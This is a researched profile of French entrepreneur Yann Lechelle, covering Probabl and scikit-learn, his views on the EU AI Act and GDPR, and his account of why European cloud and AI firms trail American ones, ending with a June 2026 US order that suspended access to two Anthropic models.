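# Yann Lechelle on the EU AI Act and Europe's position against US AI labs

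## Who is Yann Lechelle, and from what position does he speak?

Yann Lechelle is a French technology entrepreneur who thinks Europe relies too much on American technology and should build and buy more of its own, preferably in the open. He chairs Probabl, a Paris company that maintains scikit-learn, a free machine learning library that data scientists use worldwide. Earlier he ran Scaleway, a French cloud provider. He takes part in the European argument over the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. He also has views on why Europe trails the American frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

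Lechelle has first-hand experience of businesses related to frontier AI, though he has not run a frontier lab. He has sold cloud computing in competition with Amazon and found funding for software that anyone can use for free.

### Snips and Scaleway

Lechelle started as a programmer. He studied computer science at the American University of Paris and took an MBA at the business school INSEAD. In *scikit-learn & data science you own*, a November 2024 episode of the Practical AI podcast, he recalled building deep-learning models in 1992, when the field was deeply out of fashion. He has since founded, grown and sold five start-ups, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Yann Lechelle*, or six, according to OpenForum Europe's *Yann Lechelle*.

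Lechelle led Snips, which made voice-processing software, from its seed stage to its sale, according to pretalx's *Yann Lechelle*. A typical voice assistant sends a recording of the user to a data centre, where the provider's computers work out what the user wants. Snips wrote software small enough to do that work on the user's device, so the recording could stay there. Sonos, an American maker of smart speakers, bought Snips, so a French company whose selling point was privacy became part of a US one.

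Scaleway rents out computing power and storage. Its main rivals are the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under Lechelle, the staff tripled to 600, according to *Yann Lechelle*, a 2026 speaker biography from PyCon DE. The biography also calls Scaleway a "credible European alternative to the hyperscalers", which is the kind of language a company uses to market itself.

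The pitch rests on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, region or organisation to control the technology it depends on. "If you don't control your technological infrastructure, you have no sovereignty," Lechelle said in The Innovator's mid-2024 article *Can Europe Compete On AI?*, after remarking that the US has near supremacy in chips, cloud and software.

### What scikit-learn does, and how it differs from a large language model

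Scikit-learn is open source, so anyone may use, study, change and share it under its BSD licence. The licence is permissive, so companies can build the library into products they sell.

The library does applied statistics, mostly on data that would fit in a spreadsheet. For example, a bank might have a table of past card payments, with columns for the amount, the hour, the country and whether the payment turned out to be fraudulent. A data scientist picks a method and calls a function named "fit", which searches the table for the pattern that best separates fraud from everything else. A second function, "predict", uses that pattern to classify a new payment as fraudulent or not. Other users forecast when a machine will break down, sort customers into groups, or look for signs of disease in patient records. All of this can run on ordinary processors, and with many of the methods a person can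 see why the model gave a particular answer.

A large language model is much bigger. It is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text, using expensive specialised chips, until it can plausibly continue a passage. Lechelle compares these fields to Russian dolls, with machine learning inside AI, deep learning inside machine learning, and language models inside deep learning. Scikit-learn covers machine learning other than deep learning. For deep learning, most people use PyTorch (from Meta) or TensorFlow (from Google).

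On Practical AI, Lechelle said his intuition was that scikit-learn, a library for the older kind of AI, accounts for 80% of machine-learning uses, and that people in the trade tell him it is more like 90 or 95%. He cited no survey, and he sells services around the library. He also conceded that language models might one day make the library obsolete. A year later, in The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, he said more bluntly that language models either do not deal with tables of numbers or do so in a way that is "massively inefficient".

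That distinction has since become less clear. In June 2026, in *Intel and Probabl announce collaboration to accelerate scikit-learn*, Lechelle presented Probabl as a "tabular AI company" whose software lets teams use AI agents and foundation models built for tables. Over the summer, Probabl's newsletter, indexed in Reletter's *Probabl*, reported that downloads of the core Python data-science libraries had grown significantly faster since AI coding agents arrived. If the agents are causing that growth, the frontier labs are increasing the use of scikit-learn.

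Total downloads rose from 1.5 billion in mid-2024 to 4.8 billion by June 2026, with more than 2 billion of those in the final twelve months. Automated systems reinstall such libraries constantly, so the number of users is far smaller. According to The Innovator, about 25% of downloads in 2024 came from China, 22% from the US and 3% from France. France nevertheless pays a good part of the tool's costs.

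Openness is harder to define for a language model than for a library like this one. Many developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (weights) but withholding the data or the training code. Lechelle prefers to reserve the term "open source" for models whose code and data are both available, so that outsiders can rebuild them from scratch. In a LinkedIn post that The Innovator quoted, he welcomed an effort to define openness in AI as a way to avoid "open source washing".

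### From Inria to Probabl

Scikit-learn's origins are less French than its later politics might suggest. Google paid for David Cournapeau's work on the library in 2007 through a summer programme for students, according to scikit-learn's *Institutional support*. Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, then became its main supporter for at least a decade, mainly by employing many of the core maintainers. The first public release came in 2010.

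In June 2024, Gaël Varoquaux, an Inria researcher who helped build scikit-learn, described how the team came to approach Lechelle. Funding had always been a struggle, because a good library is independent and easy to leave, which rules out the usual ways of making money from software. Around 2021 the French government, which wanted to keep some technological autonomy over sensitive data, offered Inria "dozens of millions of Euros" to build a wider set of shared tools around the library. In return it required a plan for sustaining the work and private investment to back it. Varoquaux admitted that this was not his strength, so the team approached Lechelle, who by his own account is not a data scientist and spent some time finding out whether the project was any good.

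Inria received its formal mandate in May 2022, according to Caulier (2025) in *Software Heritage et Scikit-learn, ou la « bibliothèque d’Alexandrie » du code source*. The mandate led to P16, a five-year public-private programme under Measure 16 of France's national AI strategy. According to a presentation by P16 (2025), Inria looks for promising libraries, assesses them and brings them close to industrial quality, while Probabl completes that work and sells products, services and training. France 2030, the state's investment plan, funds the programme. It set aside €32 million for open-source tools, part of which goes to Probabl.

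Inria spun off Probabl in 2023, and the scikit-learn team moved there in February 2024. Lechelle had drafted the governance before the company existed. Shares and board seats are split among three groups (outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions) so that none can run the company alone. Probabl has the French legal status of a mission-driven company, and its bylaws include its open-source purpose. Inria still owns the scikit-learn brand, and Probabl can lose the use of it if it strays from the mission.

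Lechelle has called Probabl the "official and exclusive operator" of scikit-learn, but a community of contributors governs the project. Guillaume Lemaitre, a Probabl engineer who appeared on the podcast with Lechelle, estimated that about half of the core team works outside the company.

Lechelle was still Probabl's CEO in October 2025. By June 2026 he was signing as executive president and chairman, and Reletter lists François Méro as CEO. Several older online biographies still call Lechelle the CEO.

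### How a free library is supposed to pay

Probabl models itself on Red Hat, the American company that grew large by selling support for the free operating system Linux. Probabl gives the scikit-learn library away and charges for related services. About ten of its roughly 35 employees (as of 2025) work on open source, and Lechelle describes them as a cost that the other activities have to cover. Scikit-learn's list of sponsors includes Chanel, BNP Paribas and Michelin, which all pay through Probabl. The company also sells consulting and training, and in November 2024 it launched the first official scikit-learn certificate, which drew some 600 registrations within a couple of days, many from India.

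The larger bet is Skore, a paid product that helps teams of data scientists work together and keep track of their models. A pharmaceutical company, a bank and a luxury-goods group were testing it in October 2025, ahead of a commercial release planned for early 2026. Lechelle calls the arrangement "reversible" because a customer with more time than money can stop paying and go back to running the free software in-house.

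Probabl raised €5.5 million in 2024 from Mozilla Ventures, Apertu Capital and individual investors. In October 2025 it raised another €13 million (Sifted, *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan’s AI raises €13m seed*, 2025). The French venture firm Serena and the hedge fund Capital Fund Management led that round. Mozilla Ventures invested again, and French Tech Souveraineté, a state fund, also took part. The French state and Inria are both shareholders, and Lechelle told Sifted that many private investors expected this "cohabitation" to be too complicated politically.

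He calls the €18.5 million total the largest seed funding in Europe for a company of this type, but it is small compared with what companies that train large models raise. H, a Paris start-up founded by former Google DeepMind scientists, raised $220 million in its seed round in 2024. Probabl is not trying to compete with OpenAI, and could not do so on €18.5 million.

It is still unclear whether the model works. In January 2025 Caulier quoted Lechelle naming break-even as a goal alongside "societal dividends", and called the mission ambitious and delicate. The plan is to list on the stock exchange eventually and never to sell the company, whereas Red Hat sold itself to IBM for $34 billion.

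### The bodies he speaks through

A good deal of what Lechelle has put into the public debate is collective work.

| Body | What it is | His part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub France IA | An association of French companies and other organisations working on AI | Co-founding member; board member and vice-president as of 2025 |
| EuroStack foundation | The organisation behind an industry-led campaign for European supply at every layer of digital technology | Board member |
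| Digital Resilience Index (IRN) | A scoring method by which an organisation measures its technological dependencies | Co-founder |
| France 2030 committees | Panels that advise the prime minister's office on investments under the France 2030 plan | Digital expert |
| France Digitale | A lobby group for French start-ups and their investors | Co-founding member |

He is also an entrepreneur-in-residence at INSEAD, where he has written with two academics, Theodoros Evgeniou and Ludo Van der Heyden, about how start-ups should govern themselves. In one article, they described OpenAI's leadership crisis as a warning about weak governance. Probabl's elaborate share structure fits his interest in governance.

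These roles affect how confidently a statement can be attributed to Lechelle. His interviews, talks and 2025 book *Ouvertarisme*, which argues for openness as an industrial strategy, give his own position. He was willing to sign the Hub France IA texts that list him among several names, but their wording may be a compromise. A EuroStack foundation paper is weaker evidence of his views, since a board member need not agree with every line an organisation publishes.

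### What he stands to gain

Lechelle used to run Scaleway, a European cloud company, and now chairs Probabl, an open-source company. He supports policies that would benefit both kinds of company. If public bodies had to buy more from European suppliers, some of that spending would go to firms like Scaleway. If they also preferred open source, Probabl, which already hopes to sell to government, would be well placed to benefit. The French state both funds Probabl and owns shares in it. Lechelle has also advised on investments under France 2030, the plan that pays for P16, but that does not mean he had any say over Probabl's own funding.

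Lechelle also has a less obvious commercial interest in regulation itself. On the podcast he spoke of "an age of liability" in which companies must be able to find out why a model produced a given result, and he offered scikit-learn as a transparent alternative to the "black box" of deep learning. Varoquaux lists regulatory compliance among the features that Probabl planned to sell to large firms. A rule that makes a bank explain its automated decisions gives the bank a reason to contact Probabl, so Lechelle's being a start-up founder doesn't necessarily mean that he wants less regulation.

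A complete break with the United States would hurt him, though. Nvidia sponsors scikit-learn and employs one of its core maintainers full-time, Microsoft paid for another until 2026, and Intel became a partner this June. Probabl's case to customers also depends on the library being used worldwide.

Lechelle's interests don't make his arguments wrong. They hardly matter when he cites figures on cloud market share or public spending, which are the same whoever quotes them. They matter more when he vouches for something from experience, such as a European cloud's ability to do an American one's job, because listeners are then trusting someone who has sold the product. That experience is also the best reason to listen to him. He has accepted some real limits on his own gain too, which suggests that he probably cares about more than the payout. He gave up the freedom to change the licence and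 agreed to a shareholding structure that, by his own account, made the company hard to fund.

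## Does he think the AI Act helps or hinders European AI?

Lechelle wants Europe to regulate technology, but he thinks its rules have hurt small European companies more than the American giants. He has said little about the AI Act specifically. The clearest text on it under his name is a chapter of Hub France IA's *Manifeste pour la souveraineté technologique et l’autonomie stratégique du numérique* (2025), which lists him as a vice-president alongside the association's president and managing director.

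In that chapter, the association calls regulation necessary to protect citizens and companies while encouraging innovation. It accepts the AI Act, which it describes as a law about the uses of AI, but worries that officials will apply it in a bureaucratic and overcomplicated way. To avoid this, it wants them to work closely with people in the trade.

Lechelle's own words are harsher. The Hub consulted him for *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, a white paper by Cronel, Epalle and colleagues that it published in April 2026. The paper quotes him calling the regulation "very complex, very heavy" and saying that it risks slowing European companies "without really protecting citizens". He does not name a law in the quoted sentence, but it appears in a passage about the AI Act.

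He gave a fuller account under oath on 26 March 2026, when he and the economist Cristina Caffarra represented EuroStack before a French parliamentary committee investigating digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), Lechelle doubted that economic regulation, the kind meant to rein in dominant firms, has worked. But he called rules that protect European values "indispensable" and wanted more of them, such as a duty on social networks to make their algorithms transparent. He didn't say which kind of regulation he considers the AI Act to be. Its stated aims of safety and fundamental rights would put it among the rules he considers indispensable, though the white paper quotation suggests he doubts that it achieves those aims.

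It is unclear whether his view changed between 2025 and 2026, because the earlier text is a collective work. The Hub's view did change. In 2025 it described the Act as a law about uses of AI, but a year later Cronel and colleagues complained that the original version of the Act tends to regulate the technology itself.

### The GDPR as his test case

Lechelle's main example at the hearing was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He thinks it did an extraordinary job of exporting a European value as far as California. Meta had to adapt or risk losing 4% of its turnover. He concluded that such companies comply when a rule is clear and has real consequences.

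He said the economic effect in Europe was negative. A company with billions of users needs almost the same effort to protect their data as a company with thousands. Five dominant firms each made that effort once, but so did many small European firms. Everyone did the same thing, so Europe gained no commercial advantage from writing the rule.

Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, asked him for studies. He said he had none and was reasoning from his experience as a supplier. Some research supports him. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. The sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018. Janssen and colleagues found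 a more lasting effect in Google's app store, where the GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the arrival of new ones.

Like the GDPR, the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe and sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover, up to 7% for prohibited practices and 3% for most other breaches. So it has the consequences Lechelle asks for, but it is much less clear than the GDPR.

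### How the Act treats open source

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. An AI system is something people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may be part of thousands of systems.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, or high-risk systems, meaning those with a use the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring. The transparency duties also still apply, so the developer of an open-source chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Systems outside these categories have few duties under the Act anyway, so the exemption removes fewer duties than it appears to.

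The concession for general-purpose models is more useful. Normally a provider must:

- write technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider that releases its model openly doesn't have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify, it must let anyone use, change and share the model, and it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still has to provide the copyright policy and the training summary.

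The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or the training code. A company could therefore get the Act's open-source concession for a model that doesn't meet Lechelle's stricter definition of open source.

The concession does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must meet every requirement listed above, and must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

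The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show providers how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French lab Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The heaviest duties for models fall mainly on American frontier labs, although Mistral's largest models may also cross the systemic-risk threshold. This counts against the claim that the Act mostly burdens Europeans.

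Lechelle does not appear to have commented publicly on the open-source exemption, the Code of Practice or the 2026 amendment to the Act. When Chatelain mentioned at the hearing that the planned "omnibus" might bring complications, Lechelle answered only about the GDPR.

### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act this summer. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 as part of a larger package. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI part and rushed it through so that it would take effect before the high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. French senators objected to the haste. Proposed changes to the GDPR remained under negotiation.

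The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review, which warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that most of the transparency duties did too.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
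| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

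The delay happened partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to check their compliance. Cronel and colleagues, writing before the amendment passed, argued that this hurt the most conscientious companies, which they took to be generally European. Those companies were trying to comply without knowing exactly what compliance meant, while foreign rivals could wait. The postponement gives everyone more time, but companies must also spend another year or more preparing for rules that may change again.

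The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This partly addresses Lechelle's complaint about fixed costs.

### An example: a bank scores its borrowers

Suppose a French bank uses scikit-learn to decide who gets a personal loan, which would be an ordinary use of it. The bank trains a model on its past loans and uses it to score each new applicant.

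The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The bank built the system and put it to use under its own name, so it has the duties of both a provider and a user. By 2 December 2027 it will have to:

1. identify what could go wrong, such as the model unfairly rejecting one group of applicants, and keep that analysis up to date;
2. check the training data for errors and bias;
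3. document how the system works and keep logs of its use;
4. make sure that a competent person can oversee the system and overrule it;
5. test its accuracy and security, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database;
6. assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

If the bank turns down an applicant based on the score, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. The bank can meet some of these duties through the internal controls that banking law already requires.

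Scikit-learn's maintainers have almost no obligations under the Act, because they published a general tool and didn't build a credit-scoring system or choose the data. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical help it will give. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of tools under a free and open-source licence from this requirement, though the Act encourages them to document their work well.

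Legislators wrote in the explanatory text before the articles that a component should lose the open-source exceptions if its supplier makes money from it, including by selling technical support, as Probabl does. On a strict reading, Probabl might therefore need a written agreement with the bank, but a paying customer would normally want a contract anyway. If Probabl sold a finished credit-scoring system under its own name, it would take on all of a provider's duties.

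Small changes to the example alter the result. If the bank used the same library to detect card fraud, the system would not count as high-risk under the credit heading, which specifically excludes fraud detection. That heading also doesn't cover scoring companies instead of people. The choice of method might matter too, because guidelines the Commission issued in February 2025 place some uses of linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest methods in scikit-learn, outside the definition of an AI system. It isn't obvious whether a bank's traditional scorecard is excluded. If a bank needs a lawyer to find out, Lechelle has a point about the Act's complexity.

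In this example, a start-up would struggle more than a bank to comply. A 2021 study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the one the Act requires. At €300,000, that would be 10% of a year's revenue for a start-up that sells credit scores and takes in €3 million. For a bank with revenue of €30 billion, it would be 0.001%, and the bank already has much of the system in place. Lechelle described this imbalance to parliament. The estimate predates the final Act and this year's simplifications, so the real cost may be lower.

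### Critics and defenders

Lechelle's complaint is familiar in European business. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter against the draft Act. They argued that it would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without dealing effectively with the risks of AI. Lechelle makes nearly the same two criticisms in his sentence in the white paper. The executives wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a specialised body. However, they were criticising a draft, and negotiators considerably changed the rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed.

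Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued in November 2023 that the Act should remain a product safety law, with duties for applications and not for the models underneath. An anonymous manager at a large company similarly told the Hub that one regulates applications, not mathematics. I think this objection is fair against the chapter on general-purpose models, but it doesn't fit the high-risk rules, which cover the bank's system because of what the bank does with it.

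Inno3, a French consultancy that advocates open source, argued in 2026, much as Lechelle does, that spending on compliance does not easily lead to innovation, and that small companies may be less equipped for compliance than large ones, for which it is routine.

Chatelain, one of the Act's defenders, said at the hearing that regulation exists first of all to protect people, especially children, so the fact that it has not created European competitors does not prove it has failed. She also asked why technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than the pharmaceutical or car industries if regulation has no effect. Caffarra had called the hope of taming American platforms through regulation a mirage. She replied that she meant economic regulation, which she considers too slow to matter.

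Lechelle answered by describing a time he took evidence to Brussels about how the big cloud companies trap their customers. The official was interested but advised him to come back often, because the same companies had the two hundred appointments before his and the two hundred after. The story gives some support to both the view that regulation helps European AI and the view that it hinders it. The large companies probably wouldn't book four hundred meetings about rules that couldn't hurt them, but they have more say over what the rules become because small firms can't book that many.

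Other defenders think regulation can help European companies commercially. Several people told Cronel and colleagues that the Act is a real democratic advance and a legitimate form of soft protectionism. The white paper allows that a trusted framework could become an advantage over time, provided Europe also learns to build and deploy AI at scale. When the Commission was preparing to loosen the Act, *Avec l'AI Act, l'Europe ne doit pas renoncer à réguler* (Malaurent, 2025) urged Europe not to give up on regulating.

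### Has the Act slowed European AI?

There is little direct evidence so far of how the Act affects European AI, mainly because much of it hasn't started to apply. The duties for high-risk systems, which would burden an ordinary European start-up most, are still a year away. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but few European companies train such models.

The Act could still have done harm in advance. A founder might avoid building medical or hiring software because the rules look frightening, or an investor might prefer an American company. Executives report such worries, and they are well placed to know. But they also have an interest in lighter rules, and nobody can count the companies that founders decided not to start.

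The timing also makes the Act a poor explanation for the American lead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the American labs already had far more capital and computing power when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Britain isn't bound by the Act, and its most famous AI lab, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014.

A better test will be possible after December 2027. Credit-scoring and fraud-detection start-ups use similar data, similar methods and often the same free library, but only those that score credit will have the high-risk duties. If investment in credit scoring falls behind investment in fraud detection in Europe but not in the United States, Lechelle will have the evidence he couldn't give Chatelain.

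## Why, in his account, is Europe behind the US labs?

Lechelle thinks Europe fell behind because its technology companies never won enough customers to grow, not because they lack skill. American firms came to dominate chips, cloud and software. Europeans rented much of this technology from them, and the income helped the American firms build or buy the next technologies. He thinks regulation burdens small firms most but is a smaller cause of Europe's lag.

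Lechelle has said far more about cloud computing and business software than about the frontier labs. He treats AI as the latest example of an older problem.

### Each wave deepens the dependence

In a 2024 interview with The Innovator, Lechelle linked sovereignty to control of infrastructure and said that open source could reduce dependence on "monolithic, proprietary and captive technologies". He added a history to this argument in December 2025, when he was in Paris to launch the Digital Resilience Index with David Djaïz, who runs the consultancy Ascend Partners, and Arno Pons, a co-founder of the association behind the index. In their joint slides, *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Resilience* (Djaiz, Lechelle and Pons, 2026), the three trace European technology spending in the US through the microprocessor, the web, mobile phones, the cloud and AI, and conclude that Europe's trade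 deficit with the US widens at every step.

The direction is plausible, but the official data are too poor to show it. The EU recorded a surplus of $225 billion in computer services in 2022, according to *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French economics consultancy Asterès. Ireland accounted for $194 billion of that, because technology companies book sales there for tax reasons.

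At the Assemblée nationale hearing in March 2026, Lechelle explained how the dependence grows, comparing it to putting in a finger, then a hand, then an arm. A big cloud provider offers a start-up prices so low they can be negative. The start-up builds its product around that provider's tools, including some it didn't need. Later it finds that leaving would cost too much.

The American companies also sell every layer of the technology as one package, whereas a European buyer has to assemble the equivalent from several small suppliers. The American companies can afford to buy firms that get in their way, and Lechelle put the combined value of the seven largest at about $20 trillion. Europe has few large technology companies, and he said those it has, such as SAP and Spotify, don't buy up the rest. An American company bought his own start-up, Snips.

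Europe's divided market makes it harder for a small supplier to catch up. OVH, one of the largest European cloud companies, has revenue of only about €1 billion. Lechelle said the companies are ready, but they are too small and don't match what buyers expect.

### Why Scaleway left Gaia-X

Gaia-X began as a Franco-German project to write common rules for cloud services, so that providers could connect their systems and customers could switch providers. Scaleway was a founding member. The association also admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, but kept them off its board.

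In November 2021, Scaleway announced that it would not renew its membership. Lechelle, then Scaleway's chief executive, thought the original aims were good, but that the dominant foreign providers had slowed the work and were helping to preserve an unequal market.

His worry was reasonable because common standards don't help a small provider much if its largest rivals can shape them. But most European customers were already using those rivals, and a standard that excluded Amazon and Microsoft would not have made it any easier to switch to another provider.

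At the hearing, Lechelle made a similar objection to Bleu and S3NS, two French-run clouds built on Microsoft's and Google's technology. He said they give France legal sovereignty over its data but not technological sovereignty.

### Capital

The 2025 manifesto chapter by Hub France IA, a collective text that names Lechelle, argues that programmes such as France 2030 have helped start-ups but do not compare with American and Chinese investment, which those countries back with protectionism that Europe does not allow itself. It adds that most of the data-centre money announced at the Paris AI summit was foreign. AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence staff, also describes most of the €109 billion announced by President Macron as foreign, with Emirati, Canadian and American investors.

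Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), roughly 70 times the €12 billion that Mistral was worth that month (The French Tech Journal, 2026, *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*). Mistral planned to spend €1 billion on research and development this year, equal to its revenue target.

Lechelle told the committee that European suppliers need customers rather than more funding, because funding comes when their order books fill. Cristina Caffarra, testifying beside him for EuroStack, said Europe has plenty of money, since it saves twice as much as the United States and sends some €300 billion a year to American companies.

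This makes sense for a cloud provider, which can add servers as customers sign up, but less sense for a frontier lab, which has to pay for an enormous training run before it has a model to sell. The Hub text asks for more venture capital, so on this point it fits the labs' needs better than Lechelle's testimony does.

The best-known case for investment is Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for an extra €750 to €800 billion a year, partly because European labour productivity had climbed to 95% of the American level by 1995 but slipped to 80% by 2022. Excluding the digital sectors, productivity grew at about the same rate in both economies between 2000 and 2019.

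Asterès is not convinced, citing International Labour Organization figures in which productivity grew by 21% in the EU and 23% in the US between 2005 and 2024. It also points out that Europe was still catching up while IBM, Intel and Microsoft were pulling ahead in computing. Europe is clearly weak in digital technology, but it is uncertain how much this has harmed the wider economy.

### Computing power

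Lechelle expects Europe to need 10 to 20 years to catch up in chip manufacturing. He worries less about this than about cloud services, because buyers own their chips but rent almost everything that runs on them. He thinks Europe can replace those services one at a time.

Owning chips protects a company's existing servers, but not its future supply. Damien Lucas, who now runs Scaleway, said in The French Tech Journal's *Scaleway CEO Damien Lucas* (2026) that the company buys all its processors from the US, which he called "a major dependency". He recalled that American cloud companies put America first when Nvidia's chips were scarce in 2023. Scaleway has ordered AI chips from VSORA, a French designer, and will install them once they are ready.

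AI also needs far larger data centers. Lucas said a room of a thousand servers used to draw about 100 kilowatts, and a single rack of AI hardware now draws that much or more. Builders now plan data centers that draw gigawatts and cost billions. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the US had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, China had about 15%, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth.

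The EU's main public response is its AI Factories, supercomputing centres that start-ups and researchers can use. According to the Hub text, these and similar programmes are struggling to deliver fast enough to compete with the American and Chinese giants.

The French AI and Digital Council, France's advisory body on AI, warned in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the data centres being built in France won't solve the problem if they mainly serve American companies. Washington could still cut off an American service even if it ran on computers in France.

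### Talent

Lechelle says little about AI researchers. At the hearing he said Europe has the skills and cited a GitHub study in which Europeans made more open-source contributions than Americans. The study is good evidence about programmers, but a frontier lab depends on the much smaller number of people who know how to train very large models. The Hub's short passage on talent is mainly about continuing training and about using European values to attract people.

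The Council is more pessimistic. It says France is falling further behind in the race for AI talent because hardly anyone in the country offers work at the frontier, apart from Mistral, AMI Labs and a few others. Mistral's three founders had worked at Google DeepMind or Meta.

Another witness before the Assemblée nationale inquiry agreed with Lechelle that Europe's problem is its industrial choices, not its talent. The Council's complaint is compatible with this view, because France can train excellent researchers and still lose them to companies with more computers.

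### Checking the numbers

Lechelle and his co-presenters said on their slides that non-European providers control 70% of Europe's cloud market. The real share is probably higher. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025, leaving 85% for foreign companies, according to Institut de l'Entreprise (2026), which cites the market analysts Synergy Research Group. The 70% figure is about right for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, the three companies named beside it on the slides. Lucas mistakenly attributes the full 85% to those three.

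The market grew sixfold over about the same period, to €61 billion in 2024, so European providers roughly tripled their sales while losing half their share. This fits Lechelle's claim that they can do the work but can't grow as fast as their rivals.

The slides also put Europe's spending on foreign cloud services and software at €265 billion a year. This comes from Asterès, which built its estimate of €264 billion in four steps:

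1. It interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies, who spent about 2.2% of revenue on cloud and software. It assumed half that rate for small firms, which gave €66 billion for France.
2. It scaled this up to the EU by GDP, for a total of about €400 billion.
3. The interviewees said that 83% of their spending went to American suppliers, or about €330 billion across the EU.
4. It estimated that 80% of the value of those purchases was created in the US, which leaves about €264 billion.

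The €264 billion is therefore the value created in the US, and spending on American suppliers is higher. Henri d'Agrain also treated the two as the same figure in his April testimony, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026). He heads Cigref, the association of large French technology users that commissioned the study.

Asterès considers the last step the least certain. If the share were 60%, the result would be about €200 billion. But the study leaves out governments and households, so the full bill could be larger. Lechelle told the committee that a third of the total goes on cloud services. That would be nearly €90 billion, more than Synergy's figure for the whole European cloud market in 2024, so either the two figures are based on different definitions of "cloud" or one of them is wrong.

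The slides show the total reaching €500 billion by 2030 because of generative AI, and again cite Asterès as the source. But the 2025 study assumed that prices would rise by 10% a year, which would bring the total from €264 billion to only about €425 billion by 2030. D'Agrain expected it to pass €500 billion around 2032, from price rises alone.

Prices are rising. In a second Asterès study, 54 heads of IT reported average increases of 8.7% a year over three years, and up to 51% at contract renewal, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026). The study projects increases of 12% a year from 2026 to 2030, according to ActuIA's *Cigref* (2026). Even at that rate, the total would fall just short of €500 billion in 2030. Cigref's members pay these bills, so they have an interest in publicising the increases.

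The EuroStack campaign has used a larger figure for the outflow, €360 billion, but it isn't clear how it was calculated. The first Asterès study gives the same number for the EU's energy imports in 2024, which it compares with the digital bill. Someone may have confused the two, or EuroStack may be counting a wider range of purchases. Annales des Mines' *La guerre du cloud doit avoir lieu !* (2023) forecasts €560 billion by 2030, but that figure covers the whole European cloud market, including sales by European companies.

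### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

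Officials feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The order was aimed only at non-Americans, but American customers lost access too, although Lucas and the French Council both described the cut-off as affecting only non-Americans. American customers regained some access sooner, when the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its access, while some early testers such as Cisco kept a preview version.

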